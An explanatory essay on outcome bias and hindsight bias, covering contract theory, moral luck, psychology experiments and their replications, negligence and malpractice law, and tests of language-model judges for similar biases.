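Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an employment contract should make pay depend on anything that carries information about the agent's choice of action, and on nothing else. More exactly, according to Duke University's *Information in moral hazard* (2025), a second signal is worthless if and only if output is a "sufficient statistic" for both signals given the agent's action. This means that once the employer knows the output, the probability of the second signal is the same whatever the agent did.

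A signal can pass this test even if the agent has no influence over it. Suppose the employer can also see whether the market was good or bad, each with probability 0.5. Hard work succeeds with probability 0.9 in a good market and 0.7 in a bad one. Without hard work, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The overall chances of success are the same as before, but the cheapest contract becomes:

| | Pay after success | Pay after failure |
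|---|---|---|
| Good market | 458 | 55 |
| Bad market | 475 | 250 |

Without hard work, failure is four times as likely in a good market but only twice as likely in a bad one, so the manager loses much less pay when she fails in a bad market. She bears less risk for the same incentive, and the employer's average cost falls from 416 to about 413. Her pay should not depend on a coin toss unrelated to the project, because that would only add risk.

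This is the reasoning behind comparing executives with their competitors. MIT Sloan describes the Nobel committee's example of a manager who influences her own company's share price but not those of other firms. Tying her pay to the share price alone rewards good luck and punishes bad luck. Some of that luck is removed if her pay depends on how the price compares with those of similar firms. Chief executives' bonuses often omit this adjustment, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmstrom and the black box of the firm*.

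Holmström's original proof of the informativeness principle relied on a simplification called the first-order approach, which checks that the agent would not gain from a small change in effort and assumes the same holds for larger changes. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that the original result may fail without that assumption. It also proves a broader version in which signals that are informative in a stronger, "global" sense have positive value in all but exceptional cases.

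Gurdal and colleagues suggest that people apply the logic of such contracts in situations where it does not hold. In their experiment, an agent chose between a lottery and a sure payment for a principal, and a public die roll decided the lottery's result even if the agent had chosen the sure payment. The principal then divided up to $15 of the experimenters' money between the agent and an uninvolved person. Principals gave the agent less when the option the agent had turned down would have paid more. They never met the same agent twice, so they could not have been training the agent to choose better for them.

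The University of Melbourne's *Why Blame?* explains that in ordinary life, a good result from a rejected venture often suggests that the venture was more promising than it had seemed and that the agent had not looked into it carefully. Principals may have treated the die roll the same way. That would explain their behaviour, but the roll would still not be evidence about the agent's choice.

Gurdal and colleagues also quote the economist Friedrich Hayek, who defended holding people responsible as a convention that guides future conduct. He wrote that assigning responsibility in this sense "does not involve the assertion of a fact." An employer can therefore withhold a bonus under an agreed rule and still find no fault with the employee's decision.

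### Moral luck

Defenders of moral luck make the bolder claim that results can change how much blame a person actually deserves. Williams and Nagel set out the problem in a pair of 1976 papers. The opposing view, called the control principle, is that only what people can control should count. Gurdal and colleagues trace it to Immanuel Kant, who held that a good will is good because of what it wills, not what it achieves.

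Nagel observed that ordinary moral judgment often violates the control principle. People condemn a murderer more than someone whose shot missed, and the law often punishes the murderer more severely. In Brownback and Kuhn's example, Oregon's minimum sentence was 25 years for murder and 10 for attempted aggravated murder. Nagel also argued that luck affects much more than results. People do not choose their temperament or the situations that test them, so a strict application of the control principle would leave almost nothing to judge anyone for. He thought that people find it hard to give up either the principle or the judgments that violate it, and he left the conflict unresolved rather than concluding that results ought to count.

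Williams challenged the idea that only facts available at the time can justify a choice. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. Williams thought that only success could justify this choice, and that the painter could not know beforehand whether he would succeed. He also thought that the kind of failure mattered. An injury on the journey would leave open whether the choice was justified, but if the man turned out to be a bad painter, the project itself would have been a mistake.

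Someone who judges decisions by what was known at the time can accept much of this. As with the surgeon's hidden skill, the painter's failure at his work is evidence that he lacked talent, while an injury is not. But his talent was uncertain when he left, so whether he chose well depends on what he had reason to believe about it, and on whether even a good chance of success would have justified the harm to his family. Williams would reply that this leaves out the painter's own later view of his life, which depends on whether the project succeeded. That may be so, but it is a separate question from whether he chose well.

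Other replies try to explain why people assign more blame when harm results, without accepting that luck affects what anyone deserves. One is that harm is some evidence of carelessness, a point Baron and Hershey also make. This accounts for many cases, but it cannot justify blaming one driver more than another when film shows they were equally careless. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman instead distinguishes how much blame people deserve from how many things they are to blame for. In his view, a careless driver who kills a child is to blame for a death as well as for careless driving, but deserves no more blame than an equally careless driver who hits nobody.

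Feeling guilty about an outcome does not prove that the decision was bad either. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a regret that a bystander would not, and people would think less of him if he shrugged the death off. Williams called this agent-regret, and the driver can feel it without believing he did anything wrong.

Blaming someone for harm, unlike rating their judgment, can express what they owe the victim, including an apology, compensation or some form of punishment. A person can consistently believe that two drivers who ran the same red light chose equally badly and that the one who hit a child owes more. But if a camera shows both drivers looking at their phones, it would be a mistake to conclude from the child's injury that the driver who hit the child had been paying less attention.

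## Hindsight bias and attempts to remove it

To judge a decision by what was known at the time, an evaluator has to estimate how likely each result looked then. People who know the result tend to overestimate how likely it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, imagine a voter who thinks in August 2008 that Barack Obama has a 60 percent chance of winning the presidency. After Obama wins, the voter concludes that his chances in August were at least 80 percent.

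Hindsight bias affects the estimated probability of an event, whereas outcome bias affects the rating of a decision. Either can occur without the other. In Baron and Hershey's case of the man who gambled for $300, an evaluator who still puts the man's chance of winning at 80 percent, but thinks less of his judgment because he lost, shows outcome bias without hindsight bias. A student might learn that a border war ended in stalemate and say this was 50 percent likely all along, when she would have said 30 percent beforehand. She shows hindsight bias without outcome bias, because she has not rated anyone's decision.

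### Fischhoff's stories with four endings

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 2003, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of real events. One described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, another a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two described patients in psychotherapy. Each account left out the ending and listed four possible ones. One group estimated the probability of each ending without learning what had happened. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different ending as true, so three of them received false information.

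These are the average estimates, in percent, for the Gurkha war from one set of 100 students:

| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told that this ending occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

Fischhoff ran two of the four stories twice with different students, which gave 24 such comparisons. Learning of an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Its estimated odds roughly doubled.

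Hindsight bias can cause outcome bias, because an error of this size can reverse the verdict on a decision. In the umbrella example, doubling the odds of rain raises the forecast from 10 percent to about 18 percent. An evaluator who makes this error after a wet walk, and then calculates correctly, will find that leaving the umbrella had an expected value of 14.7, compared with 15 for carrying it. After a dry walk, the same bias would lower the estimated chance of rain and make leaving the umbrella look even better than it was.

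The ending students read also affected which facts they considered important. One sentence in the Gurkha story said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." One set of students rated its relevance on a seven-point scale at 5.78 if they had read of a British victory and 4.11 if they had read of a Gurkha victory. Those who knew no ending rated it 4.28.

One objection is that the students were learning from the result. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won may reasonably conclude that they were stronger than the account suggested. Fischhoff addressed this in his second experiment by telling 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. This made anything they had learned from the ending irrelevant, but knowing the ending still raised their estimates of its probability by 9.2 percentage points on average. If the students had followed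 the instruction perfectly, the probabilities that the four groups gave to the endings they had been told would have added up to about 100 percent. They added up to 153 and 155 percent for the two psychotherapy cases, but only 105 percent for the Gurkha war.

In a third experiment, students tried to guess the answers of other students who had not learned the ending. Learning the ending raised their estimates by 8.7 points. The students' task resembles that of an evaluator, who has to work out how a situation looked to someone else.

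Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found the bias again. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.60, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on how people judge the results of scientific studies. That replication had 608 participants and a d of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

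Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil but found no significant difference between those who knew an ending and those who did not. When they pooled all the comparisons in an exploratory analysis, d was only 0.12. FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto (2024), but it also studied depressive symptoms and reports its result in nearly the same words, so it may belong to the same project. The gap between 0.60 and 0.12 suggests that the effect of these stories depends on who reads them or how the experimenters present them.

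### Two designs and three components

Fischhoff's experiments used the hypothetical design, in which one group knows the result and another does not, and those who know it answer as if they did not. In the memory design, the same people make an estimate before an event and try to recall it afterwards. Fischhoff and Beyth used this design when President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the trips, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

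The memory design compares a person's answer with a record of what they originally thought, so it can reveal an individual's error. But a person who remembers the number will show no bias, even if the event now seems obvious. The hypothetical design avoids this problem and puts participants in a position closer to that of an evaluator who never made a forecast. However, like the larger outcome-bias replication, it cannot show which individual answers were biased.

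Roese and Vohs distinguish three components of hindsight bias:

- **Memory distortion** ("I said it would happen") is a false recollection of one's own earlier estimate.
- **Inevitability** ("It had to happen") is the belief that circumstances made the result certain or very likely. Researchers measure it by asking people whether they agree, for example, that no other outcome was possible.
- **Foreseeability** ("I knew it would happen") is the belief that one could have predicted the result oneself.

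The components overlap, since someone who claims to have foreseen a result usually also thinks it was likely. Roese and Vohs cite experiments by Nestler and colleagues (2010) that partly separated them, but consider this evidence sparse. The distinction is still useful for understanding evaluators, because a written forecast can correct a false memory but won't stop a reviewer from believing that the forecaster should have known better. Roese and Vohs describe a manager who hires someone with solid credentials and good references. When the employee performs poorly, senior management looks back, finds "warning signs" and gives the manager a bad review.

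Several processes seem to contribute to the bias. People connect a new fact with what they already know, and this strengthens memories that fit the fact. In a study by Carli (1999), participants read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it had ended in rape. A week later, those participants misremembered details in ways that fitted the ending. This updating is also part of ordinary learning. In a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues, people estimated facts about a set of objects. Learning the correct values for other objects of the same kind was enough to shift their memories of their earlier estimates. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reports that the bias appeared alongside better estimates for new objects.

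People also look for an explanation of a result, and a good one makes the result seem inevitable. According to Roese and Vohs, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people can see many ways a future event might turn out, but explain a past event with one or a few causes and neglect chance. Even a surprising result can produce strong hindsight bias if people find a satisfying explanation for it.

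Self-esteem can increase or reduce hindsight bias. After their own failure, people often say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders, who have nothing to excuse, more often claim they knew it would happen. If this pattern holds generally, a decision-maker and a reviewer will tend to disagree about how foreseeable a bad result was, even when both are sincere. However, after Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, his supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did.

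Hindsight bias also makes it harder to learn from experience. Fischhoff pointed out that people test their understanding of the world against events, and they have little reason to revise it when an event seems unsurprising. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he describes underestimating how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence. Roese and Vohs cite a study by Biais and Weber (2009) in which investment bankers with more hindsight bias earned less. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the idea that people who think they foresaw what happened stop looking for their mistakes.

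### The average size of the effect

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. These results are close, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 when the two groups are the same size. If estimates follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means the average person who knows the result gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of those who do not.

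A shift of this size changes a verdict only when the decision was already close. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated what share of people might decide differently because of hindsight bias. Their lowest estimate was zero, and their highest ranged from 7 to 27 percent, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome information participants received.

Both analyses found larger effects in studies that used almanac questions, such as the distance from Minneapolis to Chicago. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are closer to what a reviewer of decisions sees, so the overall average may overstate the bias in such reviews. They also found larger effects for neutral results than for good or bad ones. This is further evidence that hindsight bias is distinct from outcome bias, which requires a good or bad result.

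### Warnings, payment and expertise

The simplest remedy is to tell people to disregard the result. In Fischhoff's experiments, this reduced the average shift from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues' d of 0.60 also measures bias that remained despite this instruction, since the experiment they repeated told everyone who knew an ending to ignore it. The Brazilian study found almost no bias under the same instruction. But Fischhoff's second experiment had no group that learned an ending without being told to ignore it, so repeating it cannot show whether the instruction worked or the stories produced little bias to begin with. Warnings have also failed in mock trials. In a flood case described in GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias*, 57 percent of participants who knew about the flood found negligence without a warning about hindsight bias, and 56 percent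 did with one.

If hindsight bias comes from lack of effort, paying people for unbiased answers should reduce it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, cite research in which people had difficulty pretending not to know something even with an incentive. They do not say in their summary how much the incentive helped. Under the updating account, learning a result changes which memories come to mind, so extra effort may not restore the earlier view.

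Experts could be less prone to hindsight bias because their initial forecasts may be better, leaving less room for the result to shift them, and because they may remember those forecasts more reliably. According to Roese and Vohs, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among experts, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relationship between expertise and the bias. The bias can also arise in medical training. In *Hindsight bias*, Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988) studied conferences at which physicians discuss a difficult case and then learn the diagnosis. They warned that such a session may teach less than it should if the audience leaves thinking that the diagnosis was easy to predict.

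### Imagining how else it could have ended

A more promising remedy is to ask people how a different result could have come about. Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988) tested this in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*. They asked 194 neuropsychologists to read a case history and estimate the probabilities of three diagnoses. Some were not told which diagnosis was correct, and the rest were split into three groups, each told that a different one was correct. The researchers also asked some participants to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true. According to Roese and Vohs, this reduced the bias but, despite the paper's title, did not eliminate it. Giving reasons for the other diagnoses reminds people of evidence that knowing the result had led them to overlook.

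Roese and Vohs call this method, known as "consider the opposite", consistently effective, and cite successes in accounting, politics and law. Guilbault and colleagues, however, found that studies that used a remedy did not have smaller hindsight effects than other studies. Both conclusions can be right, because their comparison combined useful remedies with useless ones, and the studies also differed in their stories and participants. An experiment that randomly assigns people to use a remedy or not is a better test of whether it works.

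Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, ran an experiment with 79 students using the Gurkha story. Some students learned who had won and then listed ways the other side could have won. They then estimated how likely the actual result would have seemed to them if they had not known it.

| What students did | Estimated probability of the actual result | Difference from students told no result |
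|---|---|---|
| Learned no result | 48.3% | |
| Learned the result, listed nothing | 58.2% | +9.9 points |
| Learned the result, listed 2 alternatives | 54.3% | +6.0 points |
| Learned the result, listed up to 10 alternatives | 68.0% | +19.7 points |

Listing up to ten alternatives doubled the bias. Sanna and colleagues think the students, who found the task hard, took the difficulty as a sign that the other side had few ways to win. Listing two alternatives cut the bias by about 40 percent, but with only about 20 students in each group, this estimate is very uncertain. Students who listed two alternatives did not differ significantly from those who listed none or from those who had not learned who won. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a long list increases the bias than that a short one reduces it.

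Roese and Vohs advise people to consider no more than two or three alternative outcomes. How people interpret the difficulty of thinking of alternatives also seems to matter. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, participants listed four or twelve ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing twelve increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, whose bias tended to fall. A reviewer who runs out of alternatives after an accident may likewise know too little about the situation to think of more.

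## Negligence, malpractice and liability

To recover damages under American negligence law, the injured party must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Whether there was a breach depends on what a reasonable person would have done with the information available before the accident. But hardly anyone sues over a risk that caused no harm, so judges and jurors apply this standard almost entirely to cases in which they know that harm followed.

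### The Hand formula

In 1947, in a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand described reasonable care as a comparison of costs. A defendant who did not take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of an injury without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only have reduced the risk, P is the reduction in probability. P × L is then the expected value of the harm that the precaution would have prevented.

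Suppose a city can eliminate the risk of a flood at a drawbridge by paying an operator $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. Hiring the operator is worthwhile only if the chance of a flood is above 10 percent a year. If the chance is 6 percent, the expected damage is $60,000, and the city can reasonably decide not to hire one. Now suppose a flood happens, and knowing this makes a jury double the odds it assigns to a flood, as Fischhoff's students did on average. The jury will put the chance at 11.3 percent and the expected damage at $113,000, so it will find the same decision negligent.

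Doubling the odds reverses the verdict whenever the true chance is between about 5.3 and 10 percent. If the true chance were 2 percent, the jury would estimate it at 3.9 percent and still clear the city.

### The same flood before and after

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, used these costs in an experiment with 76 Stanford students. Some students acted as members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator for the winter. Others acted as jurors after the city had decided not to. In the jurors' version, a loose barge and ice had blocked the river under the bridge and flooded a bakery. Both groups heard nearly identical evidence. The river had risen dangerously in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector remembered four or five cases in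 40 years. Both groups had to apply the 10 percent threshold, and the jurors were told to consider only what the city could have known when it decided.

In the flood case mentioned earlier, 24 percent of the committee members wanted to hire the operator, but 58 percent of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring one. Warning jurors about hindsight and asking them to think of other ways events could have turned out made almost no difference. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the warning may have failed because jurors didn't have to state the alternatives, whereas participants in more successful experiments did.

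The students' probability estimates differed less than their verdicts. Combining the averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report for each side of the decision gives about 9 percent for the committee members and 13 percent for all the jurors. A small shift was enough to change many verdicts because the threshold lay between these figures. However, some students may have chosen a verdict first and then a number to match it.

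Nobody knows the true chance of a flood in this invented city, so the committee members may have been the ones who misjudged it. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not materialized. If so, harsh verdicts might lead careless planners to take the right level of precaution, but they would still be unfair to a defendant who had taken every precaution that seemed reasonable at the time.

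Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, studied punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. They showed jury-eligible citizens a videotaped summary of an environmental damage case involving a railroad. Some participants judged the railroad's precautions without knowing about an accident, and others judged its liability after learning that one had happened. The second group judged the railroad more harshly. Punitive damages usually require worse conduct than ordinary negligence, but this higher standard did not prevent the effect.

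### Sitting judges

Judges have legal training and regularly have to disregard information, so they might resist hindsight bias better than jurors. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested federal magistrate judges for the bias. The judges read about a court that had penalized a prisoner for repeating a failed lawsuit. Each judge then learned one of three results of the prisoner's appeal: the higher court had upheld the penalty, cancelled it or ordered a lighter one. Afterwards, the judges chose which result they thought had been most likely.

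Of the judges who had read that the higher court upheld the penalty, 81.5 percent chose that result. Only 27.8 percent of those who had read that the court cancelled the penalty chose "upheld", as did 40.4 percent of those who had read that it ordered a lighter one. The shares of judges in the three groups who chose the result they had been given should have totalled 100 percent, but *Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) reports a total of 172 percent.

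This experiment tested judges' predictions about an appeal rather than their judgments of negligence. The judges also had to say which result was most likely "to have occurred", so some may have repeated what they had just read. Others may have treated the higher court's ruling as evidence about the law, as it would be in an actual case.

Oeberst and Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges the same criminal case to read but told only some of them what harm had followed, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. Those who knew thought the harm had been more foreseeable and were more likely to find the defendant negligent. The difference in perceived foreseeability accounted for the difference in negligence findings. However, the two groups did not differ significantly when asked how foreseeable harm in general had been. The judges were young, with an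 average age of 31 and no more than eight years of trial experience, so the experiment cannot show whether longer experience reduces the bias.

Other findings are more favourable to judges. Guthrie cites a study by the economist Kip Viscusi that found little hindsight bias among judges attending a conference on law and economics, though these judges may have been unusually comfortable with weighing costs against risks. Hastie and Viscusi also concluded that judges were less susceptible to the bias than jurors. The law professor Richard Lempert called their work a "failure of a social science case for change." Viscusi and Hastie (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, replied that he had misrepresented it. These studies belonged to a wider research programme on punitive damages that Exxon had largely paid for, which is a reason to want independent replications. Rachlinski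 and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, reviewed research on judges and concluded that they sometimes avoid common errors of judgment but remain vulnerable to others.

### Reviewing medical care

In malpractice cases, courts rely on expert witnesses to say whether a doctor's care was acceptable. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case and did not know the purpose of the study.

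The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Every patient in the study had come to some harm, so the severity of an injury can affect a verdict even when reviewers already know that something went wrong. The reviewers may have been filling gaps in the case summaries, since permanent brain damage, for example, might suggest that a patient had been without oxygen for longer than the notes recorded. This might justify some of the difference, but the reviewers would have been guessing at facts that were not in the record.

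Expert reviews are also unreliable because reviewers can disagree about the same case. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992) reports a related study in which pairs of anaesthetists independently reviewed the same malpractice claims. Their agreement about the quality of care was fair to good overall but only slight when the injury was temporary. The better agreement on permanent injuries may partly reflect a shared tendency to condemn care that ended badly.

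Reviewers may be less biased by a patient's outcome when they judge a specific action than when they give a general verdict on the care. In a survey based on malpractice cases in primary care, physicians said whether the patient should have been referred to a specialist. Changing the patient's outcome had little effect on their answers, but changing the symptoms had a large effect.

### Perceived probability and punishment

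A bad result could make a defendant seem more negligent by making the harm seem more probable, or it could increase blame directly. Kneer and Skoczeń examined this in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, which reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. Participants thought harm had been more probable when the outcome was harmful than when it was neutral, and they consequently judged the person more negligent and more culpable. If the bias works mainly through perceived probability, fixing the estimate of that probability before the trial should prevent much of it.

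Nobes et al. (2023) found that outcomes affected judgments of blame and wrongness mainly by changing how negligent the person seemed, but also had a strong direct effect on punishment. Participants usually assigned severe punishment only when they both considered the person negligent and knew the result was bad. Removing outcome bias from judgments of negligence may therefore not be enough to equalize punishment.

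In *Finding Error*, Sanchirico (2003) accepts that hindsight bias probably affects how people judge others, but argues that legal scholars have failed to separate it from the rational use of outcomes as evidence. Suppose a juror in the flood case believes there is a 60 percent chance that the annual risk was 5 percent and a 40 percent chance that it was 15 percent. The average estimate is 9 percent. After a flood in the first year, Bayes' rule raises it to 11.7 percent, above the threshold for hiring an operator.

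The higher figure is right for deciding whether to hire an operator next winter, but not for judging last year's decision if the city had only the evidence the juror has heard. If the city also had private surveys of the river, the flood is some evidence that those surveys contained a warning. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have never systematically treated outcomes as evidence about earlier decisions, and that they handle outcomes differently from one area of law to another.

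### How courts limit hindsight

In *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (1998), Rachlinski argued that courts partly correct for the bias. They can rely on standards that existed before the accident and exclude some evidence that would make the bias worse, though they cannot stop jurors from knowing that the accident happened.

One such standard is professional custom. In malpractice cases, courts have traditionally compared a doctor's conduct with the profession's usual practice, so the jury does not have to estimate the probability of harm. This protects doctors only if the experts describe custom accurately, and the anaesthetists in Caplan and colleagues' study changed their view of reasonable practice when the injury changed. A profession can also be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. In 1932, Hand ruled against the owners of tugboats without working radios, although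 most tugs had no radio.

Company directors have stronger protection. Under the business judgment rule, US courts generally do not review the merits of a decision if the directors were adequately informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. The court examines how the board reached its decision, not how the decision turned out. Hindsight can still affect this inquiry, because a report that nobody requested may seem essential once a merger has failed. A drawback of the rule is that it also protects directors who followed a proper procedure but made a foolish choice.

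Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also bars an injured person from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, though the evidence may be admissible for other purposes. The rule encourages defendants to make repairs and keeps jurors from seeing how easily the defendant could have prevented the accident. It is less effective when a judge decides the case without a jury. Guthrie describes an experiment by Landsman and Rakos in which Ohio judges considered a claim by a man burned when petrol ignited. None of the judges who saw only the basic facts held the container's manufacturer liable, but 25 percent of those who also read about a later warning and recall letter, which the court had excluded, did so.

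Courts can split a trial so that jurors decide on liability before hearing about damages and need not know how badly the victim was hurt. Kamin and Rachlinski cite research suggesting that split trials may reduce findings of liability, but jurors still know that an accident occurred. Hiding the accident itself would be unprecedented and very hard. Oeberst and Goeckenjan consider split trials impossible in Germany, partly because a negligence offence there requires proof that the defendant caused the harm. They suggest withholding the outcome from expert witnesses instead.

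These rules do not prove that courts understand hindsight bias. The rule on repairs also helps prevent further accidents, and the business judgment rule also encourages directors to take worthwhile risks. Courts have also been inconsistent, and seem to have shown the bias in cases about trusts. Judges have little opportunity to discover such mistakes because they rarely learn the true facts behind a disputed case.

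Kamin and Rachlinski warn that any remaining bias will make people spend too much on safety, but whether it does depends on which precautions are available. If the city with a 6 percent flood risk had to pay for every flood, it would expect to pay $60,000 a year in damages, so it still would not spend $100,000 on an operator. The bias would change who paid for floods without preventing any.

Now suppose the city could spend $55,000 on a barrier that would reduce the risk from 6 to 1 percent. The barrier would prevent only $50,000 of expected damage, so it is not worth building. But if biased courts always held the city liable without a barrier and never with one, the city would save $5,000 a year by building it.

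### Actual claims and verdicts

Mock trials can show that knowing an outcome changes people's judgments, because only some participants are told the outcome, but they don't measure how many actual verdicts it changes. Kamin and Rachlinski's mock jurors were students who decided alone and received no instructions about the plaintiff's burden of proof. Deliberation might reduce the bias or strengthen it. Most lawsuits settle before trial, so the bias may have more influence through lawyers and insurers who judge a case themselves or expect a jury to be harsh.

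Cooper reports that plaintiffs in Japan won only about 30 to 35 percent of the malpractice cases completed each year from 1980 to 1986. In these actual cases, with money and reputations at stake, harm alone was evidently not enough to win. But the figure cannot measure hindsight bias, because nobody knows how many of the cases involved negligence, or how many plaintiffs would have won before judges who did not know the outcome.

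Claims files contain details that short experimental cases leave out, and researchers can use them to look for patterns across many injuries. Caplan and colleagues took their cases from a collection of these files that American anaesthetists had begun in 1985. However, claims files omit patients who received the same care and recovered, and reviewers usually know how each case ended. An Australian project collected reports of dangerous incidents in anaesthesia whether or not anyone was injured, and about 40 percent of them had caused no harm. Such reports let reviewers study mistakes that would probably never have led to a claim.

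## Outcome and hindsight bias in language models

Developers increasingly use language models as evaluators, called judge models, for example to decide which of two answers is better. Although these models learn from human writing, they do not always share human biases. People tend to prefer the status quo, but Jhang (2026) reports in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that the 20 models Malberg and colleagues (2024) tested in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* preferred change on average.

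A language model could show outcome bias when it rates a decision, or hindsight bias when it estimates how likely the result seemed beforehand. An AI agent that keeps notes on its work could also draw a false lesson from a chance result and make a worse decision next time. A model that avoids one of these errors may still make another, so each needs its own test.

Models are easier to test than people in one respect. A researcher can send a model the same case in two separate calls and change only the ending. The model does not remember the first call when it answers the second, so it cannot repeat its earlier answer to be consistent. Christian and Mazor point out that such comparisons can reveal a bias in a single case, which is impossible with people.

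A model may also give different answers by chance. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent judge models the same pairs of answers twice, with identical prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9 percent of its verdicts on one set of questions. A test of bias has to subtract such chance changes.

### Rating decisions and reasoning

In an early study, *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) took eight experiments first run on people and repeated them with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. One experiment examined how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility. According to Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (2026), the models showed a much larger effect than people. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the result is weak evidence about current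 ones.

Almeida and colleagues found that models tended to exaggerate human effects, partly because their answers varied less. Lower variation increases effects measured in standard deviations, such as Cohen's d. Suppose knowing about an accident raises ratings of a driver's negligence by one point among both people and models. If the standard deviation is 2 points among people and 0.5 among a model's answers, d is 0.5 for people and 2 for the model, even though their ratings would be wrong by the same amount.

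Judge models may also overlook faulty reasoning when the final answer is right. CALM, a set of tests for judge models, calls this "fallacy oversight". In its example, one answer states that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because 3.8 has fewer digits. The conclusion is correct, but the same rule would wrongly make 3.8 greater than 3.91.

Lukassen and colleagues used CALM's 500 test items for this error, all from mathematics and science questions. Each item has two answers that reach the correct result, one clearer and better explained than the other. The test makes the reasoning in the better answer faulty without changing its final result, so a judge should now prefer the other answer.

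Eight of the judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested were typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Breaking an answer's reasoning lowered the probability that the median typed decision model assigned to that answer by 0.83, so these models mostly detected the flaw. Tone misled them much more easily. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent.

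Fallacy oversight resembles outcome bias, but this test does not measure outcome bias. Both answers reach the correct result, so the result cannot explain why a judge prefers one of them. A direct test would show a judge the same flawed reasoning in separate calls, once with a right final answer and once with a wrong one, and ask it to rate only the reasoning. Because the judge can read every step, it has no reason to rate the reasoning higher when the answer is right.

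### Estimating how likely a result had looked

Malberg and colleagues tested language models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. They compared a model's estimates when it was shown the true value with its estimates when it was not, and counted a shift towards that value as bias. The test resembles the almanac questions used in research on people.

Matsuura and colleagues (2026) studied medical cases. According to Nakayashiki, models' judgments shifted in a way consistent with hindsight when they saw a patient's complete timeline. Such shifts are harder to interpret than an error about a known probability, because a later test result may show what was already wrong with the patient. The result can then properly change an estimate of the patient's earlier condition, but it should not change an estimate of what the physician could have known.

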